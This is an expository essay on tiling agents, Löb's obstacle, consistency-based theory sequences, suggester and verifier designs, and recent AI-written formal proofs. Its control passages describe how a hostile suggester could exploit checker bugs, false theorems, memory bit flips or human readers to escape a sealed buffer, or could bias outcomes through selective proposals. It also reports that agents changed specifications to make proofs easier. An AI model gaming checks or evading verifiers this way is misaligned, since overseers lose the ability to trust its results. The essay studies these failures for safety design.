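The agents would also be safe if they all reasoned in PA. If any agent pressed, there would be something PA fails to prove, so PA would be consistent. If PA proved that a later agent will press, it would therefore prove its own consistency. Since PA can't do that, every agent presses. The paradox returns when each theory trusts the next, because an agent can then accept as true any statement that the next theory proves.

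*Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries to build the chain of trust from truth directly. Tarski's usual solution is a hierarchy of languages, in which each truth predicate applies only to sentences that mention lower ones. The post turns this hierarchy upside down. It has an infinite list of predicates True₀, True₁, True₂ and so on, with this axiom for every sentence φ that mentions only predicates with numbers above n:

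Trueₙ(φ) ↔ φ

This approach is appealing because an agent could derive its trust from these axioms, using the same kind of argument about truth that a parent uses for a successor with sensors. The post argues that this reasoning leads back to the plain descending sequence, which is inconsistent. It therefore applies Herreshoff's condition to the truth axioms, but Yablo's sentences still make the resulting theory unsound.

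A comment on the post outlines a proof that the repaired theory is at least consistent. It recommends a slightly different condition, that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC, so that all later predicates lose their axioms once the condition fails. The argument takes place in ZFC:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. Let Trueₙ apply to nothing if n is N or more. The condition has failed there, so no axioms constrain these predicates.
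3. Let True with the number N − 1 apply to the true sentences that mention only later predicates. Then define the one before it in the same way, and continue down to True₀.
4. All the axioms hold under this interpretation, so the theory is consistent.

The theory is therefore consistent if ZFC is, as with the repaired sequence of theories. The proof remains a sketch because it is hard to define exactly which sentences "mention only later predicates". A sentence can use a variable for a predicate's number, as in "all the later sentences are false", so inspecting its symbols does not always show which predicates it mentions. Truth predicates would give a parent a better explanation of why its successor is reliable, but this construction does not make the parent's beliefs true.

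### Living with false theorems

The agents in the button story make a mistake about an ordinary decision, whether to do a job now or leave it for later. Any agent that builds successors has to decide which tasks to leave to them. The repaired sequence's false theorem about ZF could seem remote by comparison, since it does harm only if the agent makes a plan that depends on finding a contradiction. Some people find the button hard to take seriously too, because many methods of reasoning fail on problems with an infinite future, and a real agent may never face one. If the agent knows that there is a last step, someone will press the button by then. This is a fair reply to the literal story, but it is less convincing as a defence of the theories, because they go wrong on such an ordinary decision.

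False theorems of this kind can also lead an agent to take measures that it expects to be temporary but that never end. Suppose an agent closes a town's water main until someone presses the button, because it has proved that someone will. No one ever does, so the main stays closed forever. An agent might also keep searching for a better way to repair a machine because it has proved that the search will eventually succeed. Both decisions depend on a claim that something will happen, with no limit on when.

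Fixed deadlines and prohibitions remain safe as long as the theory is consistent, so a designer could try to attach a deadline to every goal. The smaller tasks that the agent sets itself would also need deadlines. Even with these, an agent with full trust in its successors may put off each task until the last permitted moment, because every earlier delay meets its criterion of action.

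## Sound descending theories for restricted goals

The agents with the button go wrong because each of them trusts the next theory about too many statements. At the MIRI workshop of December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein tried a weaker kind of trust. Where Herreshoff's Tₙ has the whole soundness schema for the next theory, theirs has a single claim of consistency. Fallenstein defined the new sequence in a short note:

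Tₙ = PA + the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

The condition ψ(n) is Herreshoff's, with ZFC in place of ZF, so it means "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, every theory in this sequence is sound, and each proves that the next is consistent. An agent whose goal has the right form can then have an endless line of successors without proving anything false.

### Why the theories are sound

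As in Herreshoff's sequence, PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The short consistency proof for that sequence also works for the new one. If ZFC were inconsistent, T₀ would be PA with finitely many consistency statements added one after another, instead of soundness schemas. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent, and the rest of the proof is unchanged, so every theory in the new sequence is consistent if ZFC is.

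Each Tₙ is also sound, because its only axiom beyond those of PA is true, given that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This argument fails for Herreshoff's sequence, where the axioms of Tₙ are true only if Tₙ₊₁ proves nothing false. That depends on whether the axioms of Tₙ₊₁ are true, which depends on Tₙ₊₂, and so on. Because this chain has no end, the argument never establishes that Tₙ is sound.

The derivation by which Herreshoff's theories proved a false theorem about ZF also fails. It added the statement C, that ψ(n) holds for all n, to every theory, and it needed Tₙ + C to trust Tₙ₊₁ + C. The soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ was enough to establish this trust, but the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ is not, because a consistent theory can refute a true statement such as C, and adding C to it would then produce a contradiction.

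Fallenstein noted that the construction can avoid ZFC by letting ψ(n) mean "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀". If T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories built from PA by adding a consistency statement a finite number of times. Anyone who accepts that all of those theories are consistent must therefore accept that T₀ is too.

### What PA must not prove

The construction works only because PA cannot prove the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's theorem already implies this, but for this sequence there is a short argument from Löb's theorem. Let I be the claim that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, and suppose that PA could prove the general statement. Then PA could also argue as follows:

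1. Suppose that PA proves I.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves I, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By the general statement, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. Every Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, so I holds.

PA would thus prove "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA would prove I, and since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence would be inconsistent.

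The condition ψ(n) prevents this, as it does in Herreshoff's sequence, because PA cannot prove it for all n at once. Likewise, an agent that reasons in T₀ can prove, for any particular n, that the agent at position n can rely on the consistency of the next theory, but it cannot prove that this holds for every n. However, unlike an agent in Herreshoff's sequence, it does not conclude that the line of successors must end.

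### Goals for which consistency is enough

A parent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can rely on all of that theory's Π1 theorems, because a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 statements. Tₙ can carry out this argument. Conversely, the soundness schema for Π1 statements includes the instance for 0 = 1, which amounts to consistency, so trusting a theory's consistency is equivalent to trusting its Π1 theorems.

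Whether an agent can pass on its goal now depends on the form of do(b) → G. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". Let Intact(t) mean that the world has not been destroyed by time t, and let G be the claim that Intact(t) holds for every t. If the world runs like a computer program, only a limited amount of computation can happen before time t, so a simulation could settle Intact(t). The simulation only has to be possible in principle for each case to count as a mechanical check.

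Suppose that the successor may install a control program b in a power station at noon. Then do(b) is also something that a simulation could settle, and do(b) → G amounts to this:

for every t, the successor does not install b at noon, or Intact(t)

This is a Π1 statement, so a parent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁:

1. build → for every b, if do(b), then Tₙ₊₁ proves do(b) → G
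2. for every b, if Tₙ₊₁ proves do(b) → G, then do(b) → G
3. build → for every b, if do(b), then G

Line 1 comes from the successor's design, as before. Tₙ proves line 2 because every statement of the form do(b) → G is Π1. If the successor does nothing, the result is ∅, which leaves the world intact, so G holds whether or not the successor acts. When ∅ is a separate outcome, such as "the registers never change", the criterion "∅ or G" is still Π1 if both ∅ and G are, because it holds exactly when, for every pair of numbers, the first passes the check for ∅ or the second passes the check for G. A grandparent that reasons in the theory before Tₙ can therefore approve the parent in the same way.

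How the action is described also affects whether do(b) → G is Π1. If do(b) meant "the successor guards the valve forever", no finite simulation could confirm it, and the implication would no longer be Π1. The designer could avoid this by describing the action as "the successor installs the guarding program at noon".

Now let G be "the button is pressed at some time". Then do(b) → G is the existential statement that a certain check succeeds at some time t. The parent still gets line 1, but line 2 does not follow from the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, because consistent theories can prove false existential statements.

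The parent has no other way to prove line 2 for all the plans that a successor might consider. Suppose that one plan connects the button to a computer that searches for a contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ and presses when it finds one. The parent has proved that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it knows that this computer will never press. To approve the successor, it must show that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove the opposite:

1. Suppose that Tₙ proves "Tₙ₊₁ does not prove its own inconsistency".
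2. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ remains consistent after we add the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".
3. The enlarged theory contains PA plus "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", which is equivalent to Tₙ.
4. Tₙ therefore proves its own consistency, which is impossible because Tₙ is consistent.

Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so a successor would never find a proof that the plan works, but the parent cannot prove this. The parent can still press the button itself, or build a simple machine whose button press it can calculate in advance.

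A deadline removes the difficulty, as it did for Herreshoff's agents. A time limit on each task also works, even if there are infinitely many tasks. This sequence does not support the goal "every alarm gets an answer", but it does support "every alarm gets an answer within an hour", which is Π1. The supported goals are therefore less passive than the example about the world suggests, although someone has to choose the limits. Another way to avoid open-ended goals is to use agents with discounted utility, which give less weight to later outcomes.

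### How much strength each successor loses

Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 statement, so Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves it, and from this prove the axiom. But each successor is still somewhat weaker than its parent, as in Herreshoff's sequence.

Fallenstein measured the loss by the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, describes it informally as the smallest ordinal along which induction is enough to prove the theory consistent. For PA it is ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in the 1930s by assuming that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ can decrease forever.

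Let αₙ be the ordinal of Tₙ. Since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, αₙ is at least as large as αₙ₊₁. No sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so these can fall only finitely many times, and after some position n₀ they are all equal. An agent that starts after n₀ can have a line of successors of any length, all with theories of the same strength by this measure.

Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is ε₀ from the start of the sequence, but had not had time to check. A fact in Walsh's survey supports this. The most common definition of a theory's ordinal is based on which orderings the theory can prove have no infinite descent, and adding true statements about numbers to the theory never changes that ordinal. The extra axiom of each Tₙ is such a statement. The definition needs a language that can describe sets of numbers, so one has to replace PA with ACA₀, which proves the same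 statements about numbers. Every theory in the sequence then has the ordinal ε₀, so the ordinal does not reflect the loss.

The ordinal stays constant partly because the measure is coarse and partly because the agents gain little over PA. PA and PA plus "PA is consistent" also share the ordinal ε₀, although the second proves more. In Herreshoff's sequence, every agent could prove that the hydra always dies. Fallenstein's agents avoid false theorems partly because they are too weak to prove some true ones. None of them can prove that the hydra always dies, because that fact implies that PA proves no false existential statements. If Tₙ could prove this about PA, it could infer that PA does not refute the extra axiom of Tₙ, and so that Tₙ is consistent.

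### Stronger trust

Since trust in consistency covers too few goals and full trust leads to false theorems, an agent might want an intermediate level of trust. Logicians define such levels using n-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₙ statement. A Π1 statement has one "every", a Π2 statement has the form "for every number there is a number that passes a check", and a Π3 statement adds another "every" after the "there is". Σ statements alternate in the same way but begin with "there is", so Σ1 statements are the existential ones.

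According to Łełyk and Walsh, a theory is n-consistent exactly when every Σₙ statement it proves is true, or equivalently when every Πₙ₊₁ statement it proves is true. Ordinary consistency is the case n = 0, and it guarantees that the theory's Π₁ theorems are true. When n = 1, the theory's existential theorems and Π₂ theorems are guaranteed to be true. For each level, the table shows which goals trust at that level would let a parent pass on, and whether a program can generate an endless list of theories that each have that level of consistency and prove that the next one has it.

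| Level | Statements it covers | Example of a goal | Does such a list exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Π1 | The valve never opens | Yes |
| 1 | Σ1 and Π2 | Someone eventually presses the button; every alarm eventually gets an answer | Yes |
| 2 | Σ2 and Π3 | The alarm eventually falls silent for good | No |

Logicians knew the positive answer at level 0 before the work on agents. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program could generate a list of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found such a list whose theories are all sound, and Smoryński's 1985 book on self-reference records the result. Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence was therefore another example of such a list, but Fallenstein's note added the connection to goals.

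Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a list at level 1. They started from EA, a theory of arithmetic much weaker than PA, and imagined levels above it, each of which adds the claim that the level below is 1-consistent. They also used IΣ₂, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. The nth theory in their list is EA plus this axiom:

some number p codes a proof in IΣ₂ of a false existential statement, and the theory p − n levels above EA is 1-consistent

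For any particular n, EA can check the first n numbers and confirm that none codes such a proof. So p is greater than n, and at least one level remains, which the nth theory can use to prove that the next theory is 1-consistent. The method resembles Weaver's endless list of constants, since it counts down from a number so large that repeatedly subtracting one never brings it to zero.

No ordinary number p has the required property, because IΣ₂ is sound. Each theory in the list therefore contains a false axiom. At level 1, a version of Gödel's second theorem guarantees that every Π2 consequence is still true, but an agent could draw false conclusions about a more complex goal.

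Łełyk and Walsh's later construction can avoid the false axiom. When it starts from PA at level 1, each theory is PA plus the true axiom that the next theory is 1-consistent. The construction replaces ψ(n) with the condition that every existential statement with a proof up to n in a stronger theory is true. Agents using these theories could pass on the goal that someone eventually presses the button, which the 2013 sequence could not support.

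If all the theories are sound, some agent presses the button, so the story in which every agent leaves it to the next cannot happen. If no agent ever pressed it, each would have waited because it had proved that a later agent would, and those theorems would be false.

Why the argument for waiting fails depends on how long the agents search for proofs. If they search without limit, the claim that a later agent will press is a Σ2 statement, which trust at level 1 does not cover. If each agent stops after a fixed time, the claim is only existential and trust at level 1 covers it, so the argument must fail because the agents sometimes run out of time before they can prove that the next theory can be trusted.

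They run out because checking the condition can take a lot of computation. For the 2013 sequence, a computer has to check whether one number codes a proof of a contradiction. At level 1 it has to confirm existential statements by finding numbers that satisfy them, and a short proof can show that such a number exists even when it is too large for any computer to write down. No proof, however clever, could keep the computation within a simple limit for every n. If one did, every agent would find its reason to wait, none would press, and the theories would have proved something false.

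This is a serious drawback for an agent that has to finish deliberating. Approving a successor at level 1 requires the same time-consuming proof as waiting does. Although the list of theories is infinite, a line of real agents would soon reach a successor that its parent had no time to approve.

### Why programs cannot generate a list at level 2

The answer at level 2 is no, because a theorem rules out computable descending lists of Σ2-sound theories. Pakhomov and Walsh prove it by deleting the first theory from the list, as they do in their proofs for consistency and Π¹₁-soundness. The proof also shows why the boundary falls between levels 1 and 2.

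The proof requires the first theory, T₀, to be consistent with the statement that each later theory proves the required claim about the next. This statement is Π2 because it has the form "for every position there is a proof". The proof works if T₀ is 2-consistent, since a 2-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π2 statement. 1-consistency is not enough for this proof because it guarantees consistency only with true Π1 statements.

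A parent could still help to bring about a Σ2 goal, such as silencing an alarm for good, if it could prove directly that its own action would work. But it cannot have an endless line of successors in which each agent approves the next by trusting all of that successor's Σ2 theorems, at least if a program generates the agents' theories. This condition holds whenever each agent's program determines its successor's program.

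### Lists that no program can generate

A line of agents might produce a more complicated list, for instance if observations affect which theory each successor uses. Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a list at level 2 could exist if a program had access to answers that no ordinary program can compute, such as which programs eventually stop. Łełyk and Walsh showed in December 2025 that whether such a list exists depends on how a formula describes it.

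A formula can describe a list of theories through their axioms ("k is an axiom of Tₙ") or through programs ("k is the program that lists the axioms of Tₙ"). The choice makes no difference for an ordinary computable list, because every theory in it can prove which theory comes next. For other lists, a theory may prove that whatever fits the description is 2-consistent without being able to prove what fits it.

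If the formula describes the axioms, a list exists at level 2 with a Π1 formula but not with a Σ1 formula. If it describes the programs, a list exists with a Π2 formula but not with a Σ2 formula. Łełyk and Walsh proved similar results for every higher level.

The positive results are less useful to an agent than they appear. In the list that a Π1 formula describes, each theory amounts to PA plus the single sentence "the theory described at the next position is 2-consistent". A simple program could print these sentences. If each theory could prove that the next one, as printed, was 2-consistent, the printed list would contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem. So at infinitely many positions, a theory proves that the next theory, as described, is 2-consistent, but cannot prove that the printed theory matches the description.

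A parent inspects a program whose axioms are written out, so it must trust the theory as written. Łełyk and Walsh also considered this stricter requirement and showed that, at level 2, no Σ2 formula can define a suitable list if each theory can prove that the formula provides some next theory. Their result doesn't rule out lists that only more complex formulas can define, but it gives no method for building one. An agent would also need a way to find the next theory in such a list.

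### Goals that depend on endless input

A goal can fall outside this whole scale when the agent has sensors. Suppose an agent receives a number of any size from a sensor every day and must ensure that someone eventually presses the button, whatever numbers arrive. This goal refers to every possible infinite sequence of readings, which makes it a Π¹₁ statement. The goal "whatever numbers arrive, the valve never opens" is still only Π1, because any opening would happen after finitely many readings, which a single number can encode.

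Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about Π¹₁-soundness rules out infinite lists at this level, but only for theories whose axioms a program can generate. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) drops that requirement for theories that contain the base theory Σ¹₁-AC₀. Each set of axioms only needs a definition of the form "some set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property". Giving successors axioms that no program can generate would therefore not help.

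Ordinals explain why these lines of successors must end. Because no infinite descent is possible, Walsh could assign an ordinal rank to each Π¹₁-sound theory containing ACA₀. The rank falls whenever one theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. For theories containing a slightly stronger system, ACA₀⁺, the rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. Each approval among these theories therefore lowers the proof-theoretic ordinal, which can happen only finitely many times, whereas in the 2013 sequence the ordinal can stay at ε₀ forever.

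## Untrusted suggesters and trusted proof checkers

Whatever theory an agent reasons in, finding proofs takes intelligence, and it is hard to guarantee how an intelligent search program will behave. But a short program with no intelligence can check a finished proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore considered an agent in which an untrusted suggester looks for actions and proofs, and a trusted verifier checks them.

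The suggester can use any method, including guessing, learning from experience or running simulations, but it can affect things outside itself only by writing to a sealed buffer, an area of memory that only the verifier reads. Each proposal contains an action b and a proof in T that b meets the criterion of action. The verifier checks that every line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the required formula for b. It doesn't search for proofs or compare proposals. If the proof passes, the agent takes action b. Otherwise it does nothing, and the result is ∅.

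Suppose a faulty suggester proposes to write 3 and 5 in the registers, with a proof that contains the line 3 × 5 = 12. That line is not an axiom and doesn't follow from anything true, so the verifier rejects the proof and the registers keep their values. The result is the same if the suggester crashes or fills the buffer with noise. As long as T proves nothing false about the registers, a bad suggester can cause nothing worse than ∅.

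"Nothing worse" here means nothing worse by the standard of G. The suggester still chooses among the actions that pass the check, so a hostile suggester could choose one that fills the registers correctly but also erases a neighboring disk, as a successor with an added goal might.

### Humans as suggesters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine humans in the suggester's place. These people live in a virtual world whose only outlet is the buffer, and nobody outside trusts them. They may be careless or have aims that conflict with the agent's goal.

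Suppose these people receive the register puzzle. One of them finds 2 and 6 and submits the numbers with a proof, and the agent writes them. A saboteur prefers 3 and 5 but can't produce a valid proof, so the agent doesn't write them. The agent also rejects a correct proposal for a harder puzzle from someone who has a strong hunch but no proof. The verifier checks the proof without considering who wrote the proposal or why, so it would accept a valid proof from the saboteur that 2 and 6 are right.

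The people may also have excellent reasons to believe that T is consistent. But T doesn't prove its own consistency, so the verifier will reject any proof that assumes it. A more intelligent suggester would not remove the Löbian obstacle, which comes from the rules for accepting proofs and not from the search for them.

### A fallback policy in place of inaction

The 2013 version needs inaction to be harmless, which it isn't for an agent that runs the pumps in a mine. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares replaced ∅ with whatever a chosen default policy would do. Their agent makes one observation o and takes one action a, each from a finite set. It has these parts:

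- T is the theory in which the suggester writes its proofs, such as ZFC.
- EU(o, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The fallback policy f gives a default action f(o) for every observation.
- The suggester σ is a program that receives o and returns either an error or an action a with a proof.

The proof must end in the target theorem, which says that the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback:

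EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is invalid or σ returns an error, it takes action f(o).

The agent never has to calculate EU, so EU needs only a definition that proofs can refer to, whereas σ and f must be programs that run. In the mine, EU could be the probability that the tunnels stay dry for a year, and the fallback could be to run every pump at half power. The suggester could justify a new schedule without calculating either probability, by proving that the schedule removes at least as much water every hour as the fallback and that removing more water never makes a flood more likely.

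If T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, whatever σ does:

1. If the verifier rejects the proposal, the agent takes action f(o), so its expected utility is exactly EU(o, f(o)).
2. If the verifier accepts the proposal, T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. T is sound, so this inequality is true.
4. The agent's expected utility is therefore at least EU(o, f(o)) in either case.

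This argument comes from outside T, and an agent that tries to repeat it about a successor runs into the obstacle again.

Fallenstein and Soares related the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's call for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A cautious fallback such as "do nothing" is unlikely to destroy the world, and the verifier keeps the agent from doing worse than the fallback. Any further benefit has to come from the suggester, and the guarantee holds even if the suggester never proposes anything useful.

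### What the design takes on trust

The guarantee depends on every part of the system except the suggester. If the checker accepts one kind of invalid step, a hostile suggester can look for that flaw and use it to prove anything. The checker should therefore be small enough for people to examine every line.

False theorems in T are just as useful to a hostile suggester. If T were Herreshoff's T₀, an honest suggester might never have reason to use its false theorem about ZF, but a hostile one could use it to make the verifier accept the plan that floods the mine. An unsound theory is therefore more dangerous with an untrusted suggester, because the suggester may search for false theorems to exploit.

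The buffer also has to stay sealed. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. A suggester on the same machine as the verifier might use this to turn a rejection into an acceptance. An engineer who reads the rejected proposals to find out what went wrong also breaks the seal, because the suggester can then influence the world through the engineer.

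Even with all of this in order, a proof is only about the world as T describes it. If the definition of EU doesn't account for the pumps overheating at full power, there may be a valid proof that full power is the best setting.

### Proof kernels and proof-carrying code

The same division of labour is much older than the work on tiling agents. Proof assistants are programs that help people write proofs a computer can check. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), each has a small logical kernel that checks every step. The same paper traces this architecture to Stanford LCF and says it took its settled form in Edinburgh LCF. There, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions, which correspond to the rules of logic, can create a theorem. The search procedures around the kernel can be large and full of bugs, because a faulty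 one can only fail to produce a theorem.

Lean, a proof assistant that many AI systems now use, goes further by having more than one kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. Comparing kernels reduces the need to trust any single one, but it can't reveal an error in the theory they all implement.

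Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, is closer to an agent's problem than a proof assistant is, because the host computer uses proofs to decide which programs to run, not just to certify statements. The host publishes a safety policy, such as "never read memory that belongs to another program". Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the policy, and the host runs the program only if the proof is valid. The host doesn't have to know where the program came from. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Like the criterion "∅ or G", the policy doesn't require the program to be useful. *L3M* (2026), which presents a verifiable harness for agents that extend and improve themselves, cites Necula's paper.

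*LARK* (2026) applies a similar division to AI-written programs for graphics processors. The AI that writes a program is untrusted, and the system requires a proof in Lean that the program matches its specification. The designers still have to trust a table of what each hardware operation does, which they tested against real hardware. The system rejects any program that uses an operation missing from the table. If a program fails because it is wrong, the system returns it to the AI with an explanation. This feedback is safe because the next attempt must pass the same check.

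### A suggester that knows more than the verifier

All these designs rely on a property of logic called monotonicity. If T proves a statement, T with extra axioms also proves it. A suggester may have information that the verifier lacks, but none of it can invalidate a proof that 2 × 6 = 12. The verifier can therefore check a proof without considering the suggester's other information.

Probabilities lack this property, since a new fact can make a likely event unlikely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed the consequence with a coin. Suppose that an action pays $50 if a hidden coin shows heads and $10 if it shows tails, and that the agent accepts any action whose average payoff is at least $20. The average is:

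½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30

Their paper gives $25, but this slip doesn't matter because both figures are above the threshold. The suggester can prove that the average is high enough, and the verifier accepts the proof. But suppose the suggester has seen the flip and proposes the action only when the coin lands tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it takes the action. The proof is correct, but it gives the average over all flips, and the agent acts only on the flips the suggester selects.

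If the agent has a fallback worth exactly $20, this suggester leaves it with $20 after heads and $10 after tails, an average of $15. The agent would do better to ignore the suggester. A friendly suggester with the same information would propose the action only after heads, raising the average to $35. The suggester's knowledge can thus help or harm the agent, even though the proof is the same in both cases.

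The verifier could try to take the selection into account. If the suggester proposes the action with probability p after heads and q after tails, the average payoff of a proposed action is:

(50p + 10q) / (p + q)

This is at least $20 only if p is at least a third of q. The verifier would need information about the suggester's behavior to check that, and the design was meant to make such information unnecessary.

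It could instead require a proof that the action pays at least $20 however the coin lands. This would block the bad proposal, but also every action with a small chance of a poor result, which includes most actions in an uncertain world.

The 2014 version avoids the problem by giving the suggester only the observation o, which EU(o, a) already takes into account. If the coin is visible in o, the expected utility after tails is based on $10, and the proof fails. If the coin is not visible, the suggester can't base its proposals on it. This works only if the suggester gets no other information about the coin, including through its design. For example, a programmer who had seen tails could write a suggester that always proposes the action. The seal must therefore block information going in as well as out, so the suggester can't gather its own evidence, which might otherwise be its most useful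 ability.

### AI systems that write proofs

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remarked that machines could not prove theorems about large systems unaided. A suggester that could find such proofs was then hypothetical. That changed in late 2025, according to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to F*, a language for writing verified programs. New language models began to work as agents that write a proof, read the checker's errors and try again. F*'s developers have since used agents to write a verified garbage collector for OCaml and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Each runs to more than 100,000 lines of programs and proofs.

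What AI can prove about software has changed within months. In February 2026, de Moura noted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks but could not yet prove it correct. By the end of March, de Moura reported in the talk *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that the translation works. The main theorem is that compressing any data below a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

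Other results from 2026 show how general the ability is. Yao found that GPT-5.4 could write verified Lean code for 95% of 423 specifications when given up to 50 attempts at each. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, let an agent choose how to prove lemmas in the proof assistant Coq and accepted only proofs that passed the kernel's check. The agent proved all 318 lemmas in one library, where earlier provers based on language models had proved about one in eight. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, verified, for any number of cores, a processor design that runs instructions out of order. They designed the specifications and the main invariants, and agents wrote most of the proofs.

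The largest of these projects verified a whole operating system, xv6, down to the bytes that the processor executes (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). xv6 is a small Unix system for teaching, with 6,657 lines of code. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs in 102 days. The top theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the console can show only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

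The 2013 remark is therefore out of date about writing proofs, but "unaided" still needs qualifying. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof themselves and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Several times they had to stop an agent that had worked for days without making progress, throw away its work and restate the task. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both code and proofs for entire software projects, found that on harder cases the agents' changes break existing proofs or stop other parts from compiling. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a multi-agent framework for chip verification that automates only about 40% of the work from end to end.

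In the xv6 project, nobody has to read the agents' proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks them. But people still have to make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines of an existing model of the processor. That model, which is the description of the world in this case, had a bug that under certain conditions let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted.

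Errors in the statements are harder to catch than errors in the proofs. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. Much later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that their crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they had not read in full. Rute (2025) warned of a related trick in Lean, where contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem make it trivial to prove. As a safeguard, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model reviewer that checks whether the proposed proof still proves the original statement.

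The 2014 design offers some protection here because the verifier fixes the target theorem, so the suggester can't replace it with an easier one. But the designers still have to define EU, and a mistake like the one with the fresh disk could also go unnoticed in that definition.

A hostile suggester would look for flaws in code that a proof doesn't cover, and tests of the zlib translation found two. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), kirancodes had an AI agent attack the translation with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified, and Lean's runtime, the supporting code under every Lean program, could write past the end of a block of memory.

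The xv6 theorem also allows something like ∅. It limits what the console may show but doesn't require it to show anything, so a system that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does produce output.

### Proposals for new axioms

In these projects, the AI looks for proofs within a theory that people have chosen. In *climber*, a small project in Lean, a language model is meant to propose additions to the theory itself. Each proposal includes an axiom schema and a certificate, which is a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true. Lean's kernel checks the certificate and admits or refuses the schema. The project includes a proof that no series of admitted schemas can lead to a false theorem.

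The base theory is very weak. Its formulas contain only "if … then", a symbol ⊥ for falsehood, basic statements, and a symbol prov for "the base theory proves". One thing it cannot prove is Peirce's law:

((p → q) → p) → p

The certificate is in effect a proof by cases that the law is true whatever p and q are. If p is true, the whole formula is true. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false and the whole formula is again true.

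To show that the base theory can't prove the law, the project uses three truth values, false, middle and true, in that order. The value of "if A then B" is true when A is no higher than B, and otherwise it is the value of B. Everything the base theory proves comes out true under these rules. But if p is middle and q is false, then:

1. p → q is false.
2. (p → q) → p is true.
3. ((p → q) → p) → p is middle.

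Peirce's law is therefore not a theorem of the base theory, and adding it makes the theory stronger.

The project also adds the soundness schema for the base theory, prov φ → φ. The certificate is a proof in Lean that the base theory is sound. When φ is ⊥, the schema gives prov ⊥ → ⊥, so the new theory proves that the base theory is consistent. Adding the schema is the step from T to T+1, and Lean is the outside theory that justifies it.

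The example is much simpler than the case that matters for agents. The base theory can't prove its own consistency either, but that's because it has no rules for prov. It contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't apply to it. The project's description calls the example a one-step "skeleton" and leaves repeated steps for later work.

In the working version, a Claude model proposes a schema in each round and gets one more try if Lean reports an error. It typically offers laws of classical logic, such as Peirce's law or the rule that two negations cancel out. Either one extends the base theory to full classical propositional logic, so adding the other afterwards lets the theory prove nothing new. The kernel still accepts the second schema, because the certificate has to show only that a schema is true, not that it is useful. As in the 2013 design, the only harm a poor proposal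 can do is waste a round.

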